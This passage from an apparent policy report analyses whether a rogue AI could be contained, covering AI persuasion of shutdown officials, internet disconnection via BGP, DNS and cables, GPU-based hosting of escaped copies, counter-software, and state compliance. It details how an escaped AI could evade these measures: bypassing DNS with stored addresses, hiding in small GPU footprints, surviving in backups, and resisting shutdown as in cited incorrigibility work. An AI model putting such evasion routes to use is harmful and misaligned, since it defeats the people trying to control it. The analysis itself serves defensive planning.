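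This supports Hinton on one point: AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to persuade better than experts. The models were also older than those in the July incidents. But talking a duty officer out of an emergency shutdown is much harder than shifting someone's view of a policy by 13 points in a paid survey. The officer has orders and colleagues, and knows that a hostile AI may be trying to influence the decision. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew the issue well. Of those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That is impressive, but at that rate an AI that needed to persuade one particular official would fail about half the time.

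Other results are less comforting for defenders. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that hardly helps when a decision about a shutdown takes minutes or hours. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. Officials trying to verify an alarm could also face many plausible claims and have too little time to check them.

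When the researchers in the same study limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A playbook could therefore forbid the people at the switch to converse with the suspected system, or restrict them to short messages at long intervals. This would be easy and probably quite effective against a last-minute plea, but it would do little against an AI that had advised the same officials for years and earned their trust. The experiments involved strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. Hinton's claim seems most plausible for influence that builds slowly over many conversations.

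Persuasion played a small part in the incidents of 2026. The invented lobbyists in the AI Security Institute's tests failed, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue in June without an AI having to persuade them.

Who controls the switch also matters. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the Senate bill would leave control with the companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the government. An international plan involves officials in every host country, and its voting rule can matter more than how persuasive the AI is. Suppose copies of the AI are running in three countries, and it has a 30% chance of persuading each country's official.

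- If all three officials must approve the shutdown, it goes ahead with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.
- If the shutdown goes ahead unless all three agree to cancel it, the probability is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one argument works on all of them or none, the probability is 70% under either rule. Still, pre-authorization helps more against persuasion than it does with speed, because it can make shutdown the default, so that the AI has to persuade everyone to prevent it. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to disconnect if anything compromises them. He intends them mainly for accidents, but would consider them against an adversary in extreme cases where people could no longer carry out containment. Making shutdown the default, however, makes a false alarm harder to stop. Persuasion remains a danger after the shutdown, since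 Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to try to persuade the people who come to remove it.

### Whether containment is impossible in principle

Some critics go further and argue that nobody could ever contain a superintelligence. In 2024, Sawsan Haider, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control is unattainable. She defines complete control as being able to predict everything an AI does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. She limits her claim to general AI and superintelligence, particularly systems that keep improving themselves.

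Her most rigorous argument is a proof that Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker, a program that can examine any other program and always say correctly whether it will harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, harms people.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such T ever finishes.
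4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every T. This is the halting problem. So the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with intelligence. It applies to systems below superintelligence, including ordinary software and even trivial programs, since no checker can decide for every possible program whether it will ever delete a file. It therefore can't explain why a rogue AI would be especially hard to contain. People still contain ordinary software. They use checkers that reject whatever they can't prove safe, and accept that some harmless programs will be rejected too. They also switch machines off, which stops a program whatever it would have done next. A containment playbook depends on stopping an AI, which is a different problem from the one in the proof, predicting what the AI will do.

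Haider also points out that no AI can obey the order "Disobey this order", but "shut down" contains no such contradiction. Her argument that morality is hard to write down as rules matters much more for designing an AI than for disconnecting one. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Haider concludes that people can only ever establish safety with some probability. This does affect the playbook, because responders deciding when to lift containment will never be completely certain that the threat is gone.

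Her argument about incorrigibility, meaning an AI's resistance to correction, comes closest to existing systems. She cites a 2018 simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI could ignore shutdown commands if its reward gave it too little reason to obey. She also cites 2015 work by Soares and colleagues on designing an AI to be indifferent to being shut down. Such an AI would have no reason to resist the off switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working, and it might build successors without one. These are serious design problems at any level of capability. They show that an AI may resist shutdown, but not that it would succeed.

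Haider recommends "realistic non-perfect containment mechanisms" with a small error rate, and supporters of a playbook could agree with that. Her thesis refutes only plans that are claimed to be certain to work. No theorem settles the remaining practical worry that a superintelligence would find a weakness people had overlooked.

Gruetzemacher replies that whether regaining control is "impossible" or only "extremely costly" depends partly on what people build beforehand. He argues that people don't have to outsmart the AI if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. For example, he suggests that robots have hardware that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorization from human-controlled infrastructure. He also suggests that large power plants keep a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and that restarting them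 require two people.

Such measures wouldn't make an AI harmless, but they would force it to use less reliable methods, and Gruetzemacher counts persuasion among these. He is probably right, even though current models are persuasive, because an AI that tries to persuade an official and fails has exposed itself. The weak point of his proposal is that experts would have to list every assumption on which regaining control depends, since an AI would need only one that they had missed. He doesn't know which organization could manage a project of that size.

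### Deterrence and provocation

Gruetzemacher also claims that preparation could deter an AI from trying to take control, but only if the threat is credible. An AI might reasonably doubt that governments would cut off power to their own hospitals, so he wants societies to become resilient enough to survive such measures.

Suppose that an AI values success at 100, being stopped at 0, and continuing as it is at w. If its chance of success is p, it will try when

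100 × p > w

With w = 30, an AI with a 50% chance of winning makes an attempt. If a containment plan cuts that chance to 10%, the AI doesn't try. This deterrence works only on an AI that can plan ahead and isn't sure of winning. A simple self-copying agent wouldn't make the calculation, and a superintelligence might be confident enough to ignore the plan. Nobody has shown that the prospect of containment deters any existing AI.

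In the same paper, Gruetzemacher says systems that know they will soon be replaced "may take significant risks". In the formula, expecting replacement lowers w. If w falls to 2, the AI tries even with a 10% chance of success. This situation is common, because AI companies replace their models every few months.

A plan could provoke an attempt that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success now and expects a 40% chance next year, when it will have more resources, so it waits. Then governments announce measures that will reduce next year's chance to 5%. If the AI is content to continue as it is (w = 30), it still does nothing. But if it expects to be replaced soon after that (w = 2), its best option is to act at once.

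Provoking an AI into an early attempt isn't always a disadvantage, because an attempt with a 20% chance of success is better for people than a later one with a 40% chance. It does harm when the AI would never have had its better opportunity, for instance because its developer would have replaced it sooner than it expected. The announcement then causes an attempt that would not otherwise have happened.

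The risk is greatest between the announcement of a measure and the day it takes effect. A government can keep that gap short for domestic measures, such as hand-operated switches at power stations, by installing them before announcing them. The gap is much longer for treaties, which states negotiate for years, mostly in public. Chatham House's proposal to draft agreements now and adopt them after a crisis would make it even longer.

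## Whether disconnection and counter-software would stop a distributed AI

Even if governments act in time and the AI has not prepared for them, the containment measures could still fail. How hard the AI is to contain depends mainly on whether it still runs on its operator's machines.

A centralised AI is fairly simple to stop if its operator still controls it. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* (September 2026), the computer-security researcher Nicolas Papernot explains that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra, likewise calls an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls.

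Stopping the AI gets much harder once it acts on other people's machines. Papernot gives the example of an AI that spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Responders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". The Hugging Face attack partly fit both cases, since only the agents' footholds were on other people's machines.

The most detailed study of an AI that has spread is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer assumes that the AI has reached machines around the world or soon will, can survive without human maintainers, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Besides nuclear explosions in space, he considers shutting down the internet and releasing software to fight the AI.

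He chose these options because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with global effect. He deliberately left out cutting power to data centers and splitting up networks, which are the core of a containment playbook. His pessimism therefore mostly concerns what one country could do without a playbook. He is much more optimistic about local measures, which he believes could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes him in September 2026 as calling a local cutoff "probably technically trivial". His technical findings still matter for an international plan, because many of the obstacles he describes would remain whoever gave the order.

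### Withdrawing the routes

The internet is a collection of separately run networks that belong to telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on, and routers use them to work out a path. When a network withdraws an announcement, traffic can no longer reach those addresses through it.

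The largest networks, the Tier 1 providers, form the backbone of the internet. Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their announcements at once. But somebody would have to control nearly all of them at the same time, and most are probably outside the United States. Nobody publishes a list of them, so planners would have to infer the important ones from size rankings. Monitoring systems would also detect a failure on this scale and would probably start reversing it automatically, as their owners intend them to do after an accident.

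Even if every provider cooperates, the plan still assumes that the AI can't find a way around them, although smaller networks also connect to each other and large companies run private fibre. Vermeer doubts this assumption for a highly capable AI, which might set up new routes through systems it controls. Disconnection would work much better against an AI that relies on ordinary connections.

A more centralised version of the idea would use BGPSec, a security extension that lets networks check route announcements against certificates that trace back to five regional registries. Revoking the largest providers' certificates would make other networks that use the extension reject those providers' routes. Few networks use it, though. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version. Revocation would become more effective as more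 networks adopted the extension, but the system would also become a better target for attackers.

### Closing the domain-name root

The domain name system translates the names people use into the numeric addresses machines use. It has 13 root servers at the top, which 12 organisations operate through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the operators are based in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so Vermeer thinks interfering with this system might be the more feasible way to hinder internet traffic.

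Without the root servers, lookups would fail only gradually, because many intermediate servers store the root's records and use them until they expire. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day. By then the AI in the earlier example would have 16 times as many copies.

The more serious problem is that machines can communicate without domain names. An AI that has stored the numeric addresses of its copies can keep communicating with them while people lose access to most websites. An AI that hasn't stored them would be disrupted too, since much of the software it uses looks up names in the background, but storing a list of addresses is easy. A prepared AI could therefore get around this option more easily than any other, even though it is the one a single government could most easily carry out.

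### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

Unplugging a cable blocks every message sent through it, whatever the address, but there are many cables to unplug. Networks swap traffic at internet exchange points, and more than 1,000 of these have at least two networks connected. There are also more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers a complete disconnection physically impossible to achieve fast enough to help.

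Traffic is much more concentrated than these numbers suggest. A few exchanges, in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. A 2016 estimate put the share of all internet traffic passing through data centers in a single Virginia county at 50 to 70%. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges, together with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

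However, the share of traffic that people send over a connection is a poor measure of what the AI would lose, because two copies of an AI need only one working path between them. Suppose ten independent paths link two sites, and responders have a 90% chance of cutting each one. The chance that they cut all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the sites stay in contact about 65% of the time, even though responders cut nine of the ten paths on average. Satellites, private cables and connections within a country all add such paths.

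### What a partial shutdown would achieve

Gruetzemacher replies that responders don't need a complete shutdown to disrupt an AI. How far this is true depends on what the AI has to send. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest openly released models at around 1 terabyte. At different connection speeds, and ignoring interruptions, sending a file of that size takes very different amounts of time:

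| Connection speed | Copying a 1-terabyte model | Sending a 10-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | almost instant |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | almost instant |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | almost instant |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | almost instant |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | less than a tenth of a second |

A partial shutdown that slows the AI's connections from 1 gigabit to 10 megabits per second would increase the time needed to copy its weights from about two hours to nine days. If copying the weights is what limits the AI's growth, this would gain responders far more time than they could plausibly save by speeding up authorization. But existing copies could keep coordinating as before, because instructions use almost no bandwidth.

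A slow connection also has much less effect on smaller models. At 10 megabits per second, a 20-gigabyte model takes about four and a half hours to copy. A slow connection abroad also doesn't slow an AI spreading inside one data center, because the machines there are connected locally.

Partial disruption is thus a good way to slow a large model that has just escaped. It is much less effective against an AI that already has copies in many places, and Gruetzemacher himself expects it would probably keep spreading worldwide.

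### The hardware an escaped model needs

Proponents can also answer that computers matter more than cables, because the scarce hardware that a large model needs mostly stands at known sites.

The evidence for this is fairly good. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that data centers on the scale frontier developers use take up too much space and use too much power to be hidden. Governments can find them from satellite images and by monitoring the electricity grid. Most countries and organisations can't host a frontier model at all, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, so the AI would have relatively few places to go.

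*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 14 interviews with specialists in AI, security and open-source intelligence. An agent with frontier-level abilities has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers. The paper considers these providers the most reliable place to detect such an agent at present, though its methods have not been tested on a confirmed loss of control. They would also be a good place to stop one. If the AI has left only small programs on other machines and still reasons through a cloud provider, that provider can cut it off without finding any of the programs.

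The weakness of this reply is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Rahman discusses hiding the data centers where developers train frontier models. Barnett estimates that training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but that only a few can run the finished model. A terabyte of weights fits into the memory of 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or four newer ones with 288, not counting the extra memory the model needs while running. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but not whether 13 of its thousands of GPUs are running a rogue AI. Governments would have to close the whole site or rely on its operator to search it.

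The number of GPUs that governments can't reach also matters more than their share. If the world has G suitable GPUs, governments can close a fraction c of them, and each copy needs g GPUs, there is still room for

K = (1 − c) × G / g

copies. Take an invented round figure of 10 million GPUs and assume that governments can close 99% of them. At 13 GPUs per copy, the rest have room for about 7,700 copies. To bring that below 100, governments would have to reach about 99.99%.

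This calculation is a little unfair to the proponents. The remaining GPUs have owners, who use them and might notice unauthorized use. An AI that survives but has lost 99% of the computing power it could have used is also much weaker. But Barnett warns that smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to places where governments may not be able to track them, and that this may be practically irreversible.

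The reply is weakest for models small enough to run on personal computers, because cloud providers cannot see what those computers are doing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, mid-size open models ran on one or two data-center GPUs and the smaller ones were coming within reach of consumer graphics cards, though the most capable models might still need substantially more. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares data-center chips with those in MacBooks, which people can buy worldwide without export restrictions, and concludes that the laptops can already run many advanced and potentially dangerous models.

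Large models may not stay tied to big clusters. Outsiders can detect a single cluster with fast internal connections, but *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several networks that now split one request among machines in different places, whose operators don't trust each other. Somebody could at least identify and monitor these networks, unlike a model running on a private computer.

An AI may fail to install itself even on a machine that can run it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a controlled test of a research prototype in which 68.8% of attempts to set up a copy with its own local model succeeded, a lower rate than for launching a copy without one. This difficulty offers some protection, but the researchers expect better engineering to close much of the gap between the two rates.

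The hardware reply holds for a frontier model that escapes today, provided cloud operators can search their own machines. But it will weaken even for very capable systems, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models. A plan that lists only the largest data centers would need regular revision.

Governments could also use chips to stop an AI whose location they don't know. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggests, in Hall's article, that every data-center chip should need a message from the authorities each minute to keep working. Withholding the message would stop the chip, whatever was running on it. A network shutdown would then stop the chips as well as separate the AI's copies, unless the chips had another way to receive the message. An ordinary network failure would also stop them. The Indian Express (2026) notes that changing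 chip designs in this way could take years, and chips already in use would still lack the mechanism.

### Sending software after the AI

Software might be able to reach infected machines that people can't. Vermeer discusses two kinds, which he considers more likely to work than the other global options, though he calls them highly speculative.

Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the AI needs. They would have to break into systems, compete with the AI and modify themselves when it fought back. Ideally they would also contain a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the AI might find and use it, and because stopping the AI might matter more than removing the vermin afterwards. Without a kill switch, however, governments could defeat the AI and be left with a self-modifying program on the world's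 computers that nobody could turn off. That program would meet most of the definition of a rogue AI, even if it was much less intelligent.

Hunter/killer AI would instead look for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would have to be capable enough to beat an opponent that adapts, yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible, since the restrictions that keep the hunter under control would also make it less effective against the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher likewise expects the hunter would need to be about as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting.

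The hunter would have a considerable advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from machines whose owners were defending them. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions if an AI's abilities depend mainly on how much computing power it has. The advantage would be greatest soon after an escape. It would shrink if the AI had taken over large data centers of its own, or if it only needed to hide. Deleting a file is easy once the hunter has found it, and extra computing power would not help the hunter reach a hard drive that is switched off.

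Counter-software has a precedent in Welchia, a worm released in August 2003. It broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both had used. Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its search for new ones produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, and owners had another unwanted program to remove. A rogue AI would be much harder to remove than Blaster, which did not resist removal or change its behaviour.

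The order of the measures also causes a problem. Vermeer sketches a sequence in which the counter-software attacks first and an internet shutdown then limits whatever is left. Gruetzemacher would use the software mainly for neutralization, after containment, because it can't immediately cut the rogue AI off from the infrastructure the AI needs. The AI can keep spreading if the software is deployed before the shutdown, but software deployed afterward has to travel across networks that responders have just disconnected.

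Operators could instead install the hunter program themselves, separately on each disconnected network. This would be slower, but the program would be much less likely to escape, because it couldn't spread from one data center to the next. It also wouldn't need to break into anything. But it would reach only machines whose owners cooperate, and a careful AI would keep copies on other machines.

### Copies that survive containment

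According to Vermeer, each way of shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without using the internet.

A rogue AI could come back after a shutdown without any clever planning. Gruetzemacher expects that systems switched off during containment will probably restart by default when the measures are relaxed. The Indian Express points out that data centers have robust backup systems that save their workloads during an outage. These backups would save a rogue AI along with customers' data, so restoring the machines to their state before the shutdown would also restore the AI.

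Barnett shows how hard it is to be sure that a model is gone. Developers train a frontier model on many machines and save numerous versions during training, so many copies exist before anything escapes. Even if a developer deleted all of them, it might have no way to prove this to another government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and uses this point to argue that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained at all. The difficulty remains even if one rejects that conclusion. OpenAI had the same difficulty on a small scale when it found one more version running after its shutdown.

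The difficulty grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose responders find and remove each copy with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. With n copies, the chance that none survives is 0.999ⁿ. For the numbers of copies in the earlier example, this gives:

| Copies at containment | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|
| 45 | 96% |
| 640 | 53% |
| 2,900 | 5% |
| 41,000 | practically zero |

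Fast containment therefore limits the damage and also makes complete removal possible. If containment comes late, even an excellent cleaning procedure will almost certainly miss a copy. The assumption that each copy is found or missed independently is probably too simple, because a scan may recognise every copy or be fooled by the same disguise everywhere.

However, proponents don't have to promise that every copy will be gone. A surviving copy is harmless while it is stored on a disconnected machine, and responders will know much more about it than they did before the first escape, including what its weights look like and which weaknesses it exploited. The danger then depends on how quickly they notice if it starts again. With copies doubling every 6 hours, one survivor grows to 1,000 in about 60 hours, but automatic monitoring that stops it within 3 hours does so before its first doubling.

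That would make neutralization a permanent routine of watching for the AI and stopping it again, much as health authorities manage a disease they can't eradicate. For a modestly capable AI this seems workable, and far cheaper than replacing the world's hardware. It is too risky against an AI that could do irreversible damage in its first three hours, or that learned from the first attempt how to avoid the monitoring. Governments would have to decide which kind they were facing before they reconnected anything, probably while the disconnection was costing them a great deal every day.

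### What international agreement would change

Many of the obstacles in Vermeer's paper exist because he has the United States acting alone. He says himself that other options could become available if countries had coordinated before the crisis, and that rapid local, regional and national responses could take the place of a single global one. Agreement would remove some of the obstacles and leave others where they are:

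| Measure | What agreement would add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Control over providers outside the United States, which could also stop automatic systems from undoing the shutdown | Detours through smaller networks and private fibre |
| Closing the domain-name root | The three operators outside the United States | Stored records and numeric addresses |
| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Staff and legal access at sites around the world | More paths than anyone could cut |
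| Counter-software | Permission to run it on machines abroad | The conflict between making it strong and keeping it under control |
| Closing data centers | Sites in every participating country | Private computers, untracked chips and countries that have not joined |

The gain is smallest for the domain-name root, where the United States already has most of the operators and the main weakness is technical. It is largest for data centers, which an AI with a large model needs and which Vermeer didn't assess. A playbook should therefore focus mainly on agreements with the companies and countries that host AI chips, with a shutdown of the whole internet attempted only if these fail. It could also include selective slowing of connections between data centers, which would hold up the copying of large models without taking hospitals and banks offline.

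With an agreement, countries could also isolate their networks from one another, a measure that makes little sense for one country alone. Vermeer mentions that the United States might be able to isolate itself by controlling the large providers on its territory. If many countries did this at once, each could search its own networks while the AI could not easily move between them. They could then reconnect in stages, starting with the countries that had finished searching.

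Without such coordination, a country that had removed every copy could be infected again when it reconnected to a neighbour that had not. To coordinate, the countries would need a common test for whether a network is free of the AI, and they would have to accept each other's results. Nobody has such a test, because there is still no reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

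## Whether states would comply when their own data centers are the target

Closing data centers is the measure that international agreement would help most, but it is also the hardest to ask of a state. The host state would have to switch off machines that its own banks, hospitals and companies use, and it might have to do so because a foreign government said that a foreign company's model was dangerous. Critics expect the host state to refuse even if it had signed an agreement to comply.

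### Why a promise may not outlast the crisis

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the classic account of this difficulty. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer, and Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which two states both want a settlement but fail to reach it because one of them will later have a reason to break it and no authority can enforce it. For instance, a declining power may attack a rising neighbour because it can't trust the neighbour to keep its promises once it is stronger.

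A containment playbook has the same problem. When a government signs, a shutdown is a remote possibility that would probably happen in another country, and the other governments make promises in return. When an alarm comes, the government knows where the copies are. If they are in its own data centers, shutting them down would do it large and certain harm now, to prevent a loss it may not believe will happen. No court could force it to act within the few hours available.

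Pre-authorizing a shutdown doesn't guarantee it, because someone in the host state still has to carry it out, and the government can order that person not to. A shutdown switch that foreigners could operate would solve this, but few governments would allow one on their territory.

### A host state's calculation

A government deciding whether to honour its promise can weigh the benefit against the cost. It complies if

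q × L × D > C

where q is its credence that the threat is real, L is its loss if containment fails, D is the chance that its own compliance decides the outcome, and C is the cost of closing its data centers.

Suppose a demanding plan fails unless all n parties comply, and the government thinks each of the others will independently comply with probability 0.9. Then D = 0.9^(n−1). Let q = 3%, L = 20,000 and C = 300, with L and C in billions of dollars. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.

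| Parties | Chance that all the others comply | Expected gain from complying | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 540 | 300 | Complies |
| 5 | 66% | 394 | 300 | Complies |
| 7 | 53% | 319 | 300 | Complies |
| 8 | 48% | 287 | 300 | Defects |
| 10 | 39% | 232 | 300 | Defects |

A single refusal makes the ten-party plan fail for everyone, so a government that refuses cannot free-ride on the others. If it were sure the other nine would comply, complying would bring it a benefit of 600 at a cost of 300. It refuses because it sees a 61% chance that the plan would fail even if it complied and bore the cost.

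Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Universal compliance and universal refusal are both stable, since no government has a reason to change course alone, so the outcome depends on what governments expect of each other. Those expectations can also collapse, because if the other nine governments make the same calculation and also decide not to comply, the estimate of 0.9 was much too high.

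Governments again have a selfish reason to refuse if the plan can succeed without all of them. Suppose nine of the ten parties are enough. A government's compliance then matters only if exactly one of the others refuses. If it is 90% confident in each of the others, complying is worth 232, the same as when all ten are needed. At 99% confidence, complying is worth only about 50, because the plan will probably succeed without this government's help. When all ten are needed, the same increase in confidence raises the value to 548. Reassuring governments that the others will comply therefore gives each one more reason to comply if the plan needs everybody, but less reason if it doesn't. A playbook against an AI that can survive anywhere is closer to needing everybody.

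The ten-party example sits near the threshold, so fairly small changes tip it:

| Change to the ten-party case | Expected gain from complying | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the threat rises from 3% to 4% | 310 | 300 |
| Confidence in each other party rises from 90% to 93% | 312 | 300 |
| Three other parties have already closed their sites | 319 | 300 |
| The other parties pay a quarter of the cost | 232 | 225 |

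With a cost of 3,000 instead of 300, none of them would be enough.

The least demanding remedy seems to be for governments to act in sequence. Those with the least to lose or the best evidence close their data centers first and in public, and once three have done so, each of the rest has reason to follow. However, this delays containment. If those three need two hours each, one after another, an AI whose copies double every six hours will have twice as many copies by the time the third finishes.

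A penalty for refusing would also work, and in the ten-party case it would only have to exceed 68, but it would be hard to collect. At a credence of 3%, the government expects 97 out of 100 such alarms to be false, and after a false alarm the state that refused looks sensible. After a real one, the survivors would have more urgent problems to deal with.

### How officials reacted when they did not know the attacker

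The credence q depends on what a government thinks is happening, and RAND has watched people try to work that out in a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. Players spent two hours as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the President. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials made up the entire fourth group but only one of the twelve players in the third.

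At the start of the game, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents don't communicate, are spreading worldwide, and have begun to take over factories.

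What the players wanted to do depended heavily on whom they blamed:

- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

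The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A country can hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan and ask it for deep technical cooperation at the same time. Smith and colleagues also found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive measures, which suggests that states may act aggressively in the hours before anyone has identified an AI as the attacker.

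Some results of the exercise also support proponents. Players in all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also thought some steps were worth taking whoever the attacker was, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. A government that thinks this way does not need to be certain about q before it closes at least the affected sites at home.

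The game leaves open how a host state would answer a foreign request, because everyone played an American and nobody had to act on another government's word. In the second half, players were also given the attribution, which in effect set q close to 1. Real officials would reach an attribution slowly, if at all. In the meantime they would worry, as the players did, that another state might exploit the chaos, which would make them more reluctant to close anything their armed forces use.

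### An alarm as a rival's pretext

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A state that raises an alarm about a rogue AI could have both, since it may hold all the logs and may gain if a competitor's data centers shut down.

This suspicion alone can account for a credence as low as 3%. Suppose a host state puts the chance of a real escape onto its territory at 1 in 1,000 in any given month, and expects its rival to raise the alarm whenever there is one. In other months, it expects a mistaken alarm 1% of the time and an invented one 2% of the time. When an alarm comes, the chance that it is real is

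0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.03) ≈ 3%

If the host state could rule out that the alarm was invented, it would put the chance that the alarm was real at about 9%. In the ten-party case, complying would then be worth about 705, so the state would close its data centers even though it still thought the alarm was probably a mistake.

Washington and Beijing have many reasons to distrust each other. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centers outside China where Chinese firms rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the day after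 the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. A Chinese official who then received an American request to close Chinese data centers might reasonably see it as another attempt to limit China's access to computing power.

An episode from October shows how hard it can be to judge an outsider's warning. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), a team of investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division confirmed "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents but denied deliberate targeting or coordination, and said the activity came from tests of other developers' models. Both accounts could be honest, and a foreign government would have had little evidence for choosing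 between them.

The victim can also mistake a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

The alarmed state can best convince others by closing its own data centers first. A government that had invented the alarm to hurt a rival would be unlikely to do this, so doing it removes much of the suspicion. Closure is most persuasive from a country with a lot to lose, and a small host would prove little by closing its one data center because it would not lose much. Sharing the raw evidence would help too, although the logs may expose security flaws or trade secrets that the state would rather keep hidden.

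### States outside the agreement

A state that hasn't signed a containment agreement may let a rogue AI keep running in its data centers through neglect, because it distrusts the states asking it to act, or because it wants the AI. An escaped frontier model could be very valuable to a country that can't train one itself, and that country might keep a copy while denying it.

One state that may not comply can undermine an agreement that would otherwise hold. In the two-party plan, complying was worth 540. If a non-member also hosts copies of the AI and has only a 30% chance of closing its sites, that value falls to 162, which gives both members a reason to refuse.

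Existing alliances suggest that a single agreement covering every important host country is some way off. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial from Hong Kong, describes two rival groupings. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains, has 26 signatories. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. The editorial compares them to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but it also gives evidence that weakens the comparison. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, Kazakhstan has ties to both groupings, and Australia and Singapore continued AI talks with Beijing days after signing an American text. States like these could pass warnings between the blocs, and would probably be more useful in that role than in enforcement.

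Members have some leverage over non-members through companies. If an American firm runs a data center in a third country, Washington can try to give the order through the firm. The US directive that took two Anthropic models offline in June worked through a company, and in its November rules on remote access, the US government claimed a say over who rents chips abroad. But each use of this leverage gives the affected countries another reason to distrust the next alarm.

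### The channel between Washington and Beijing

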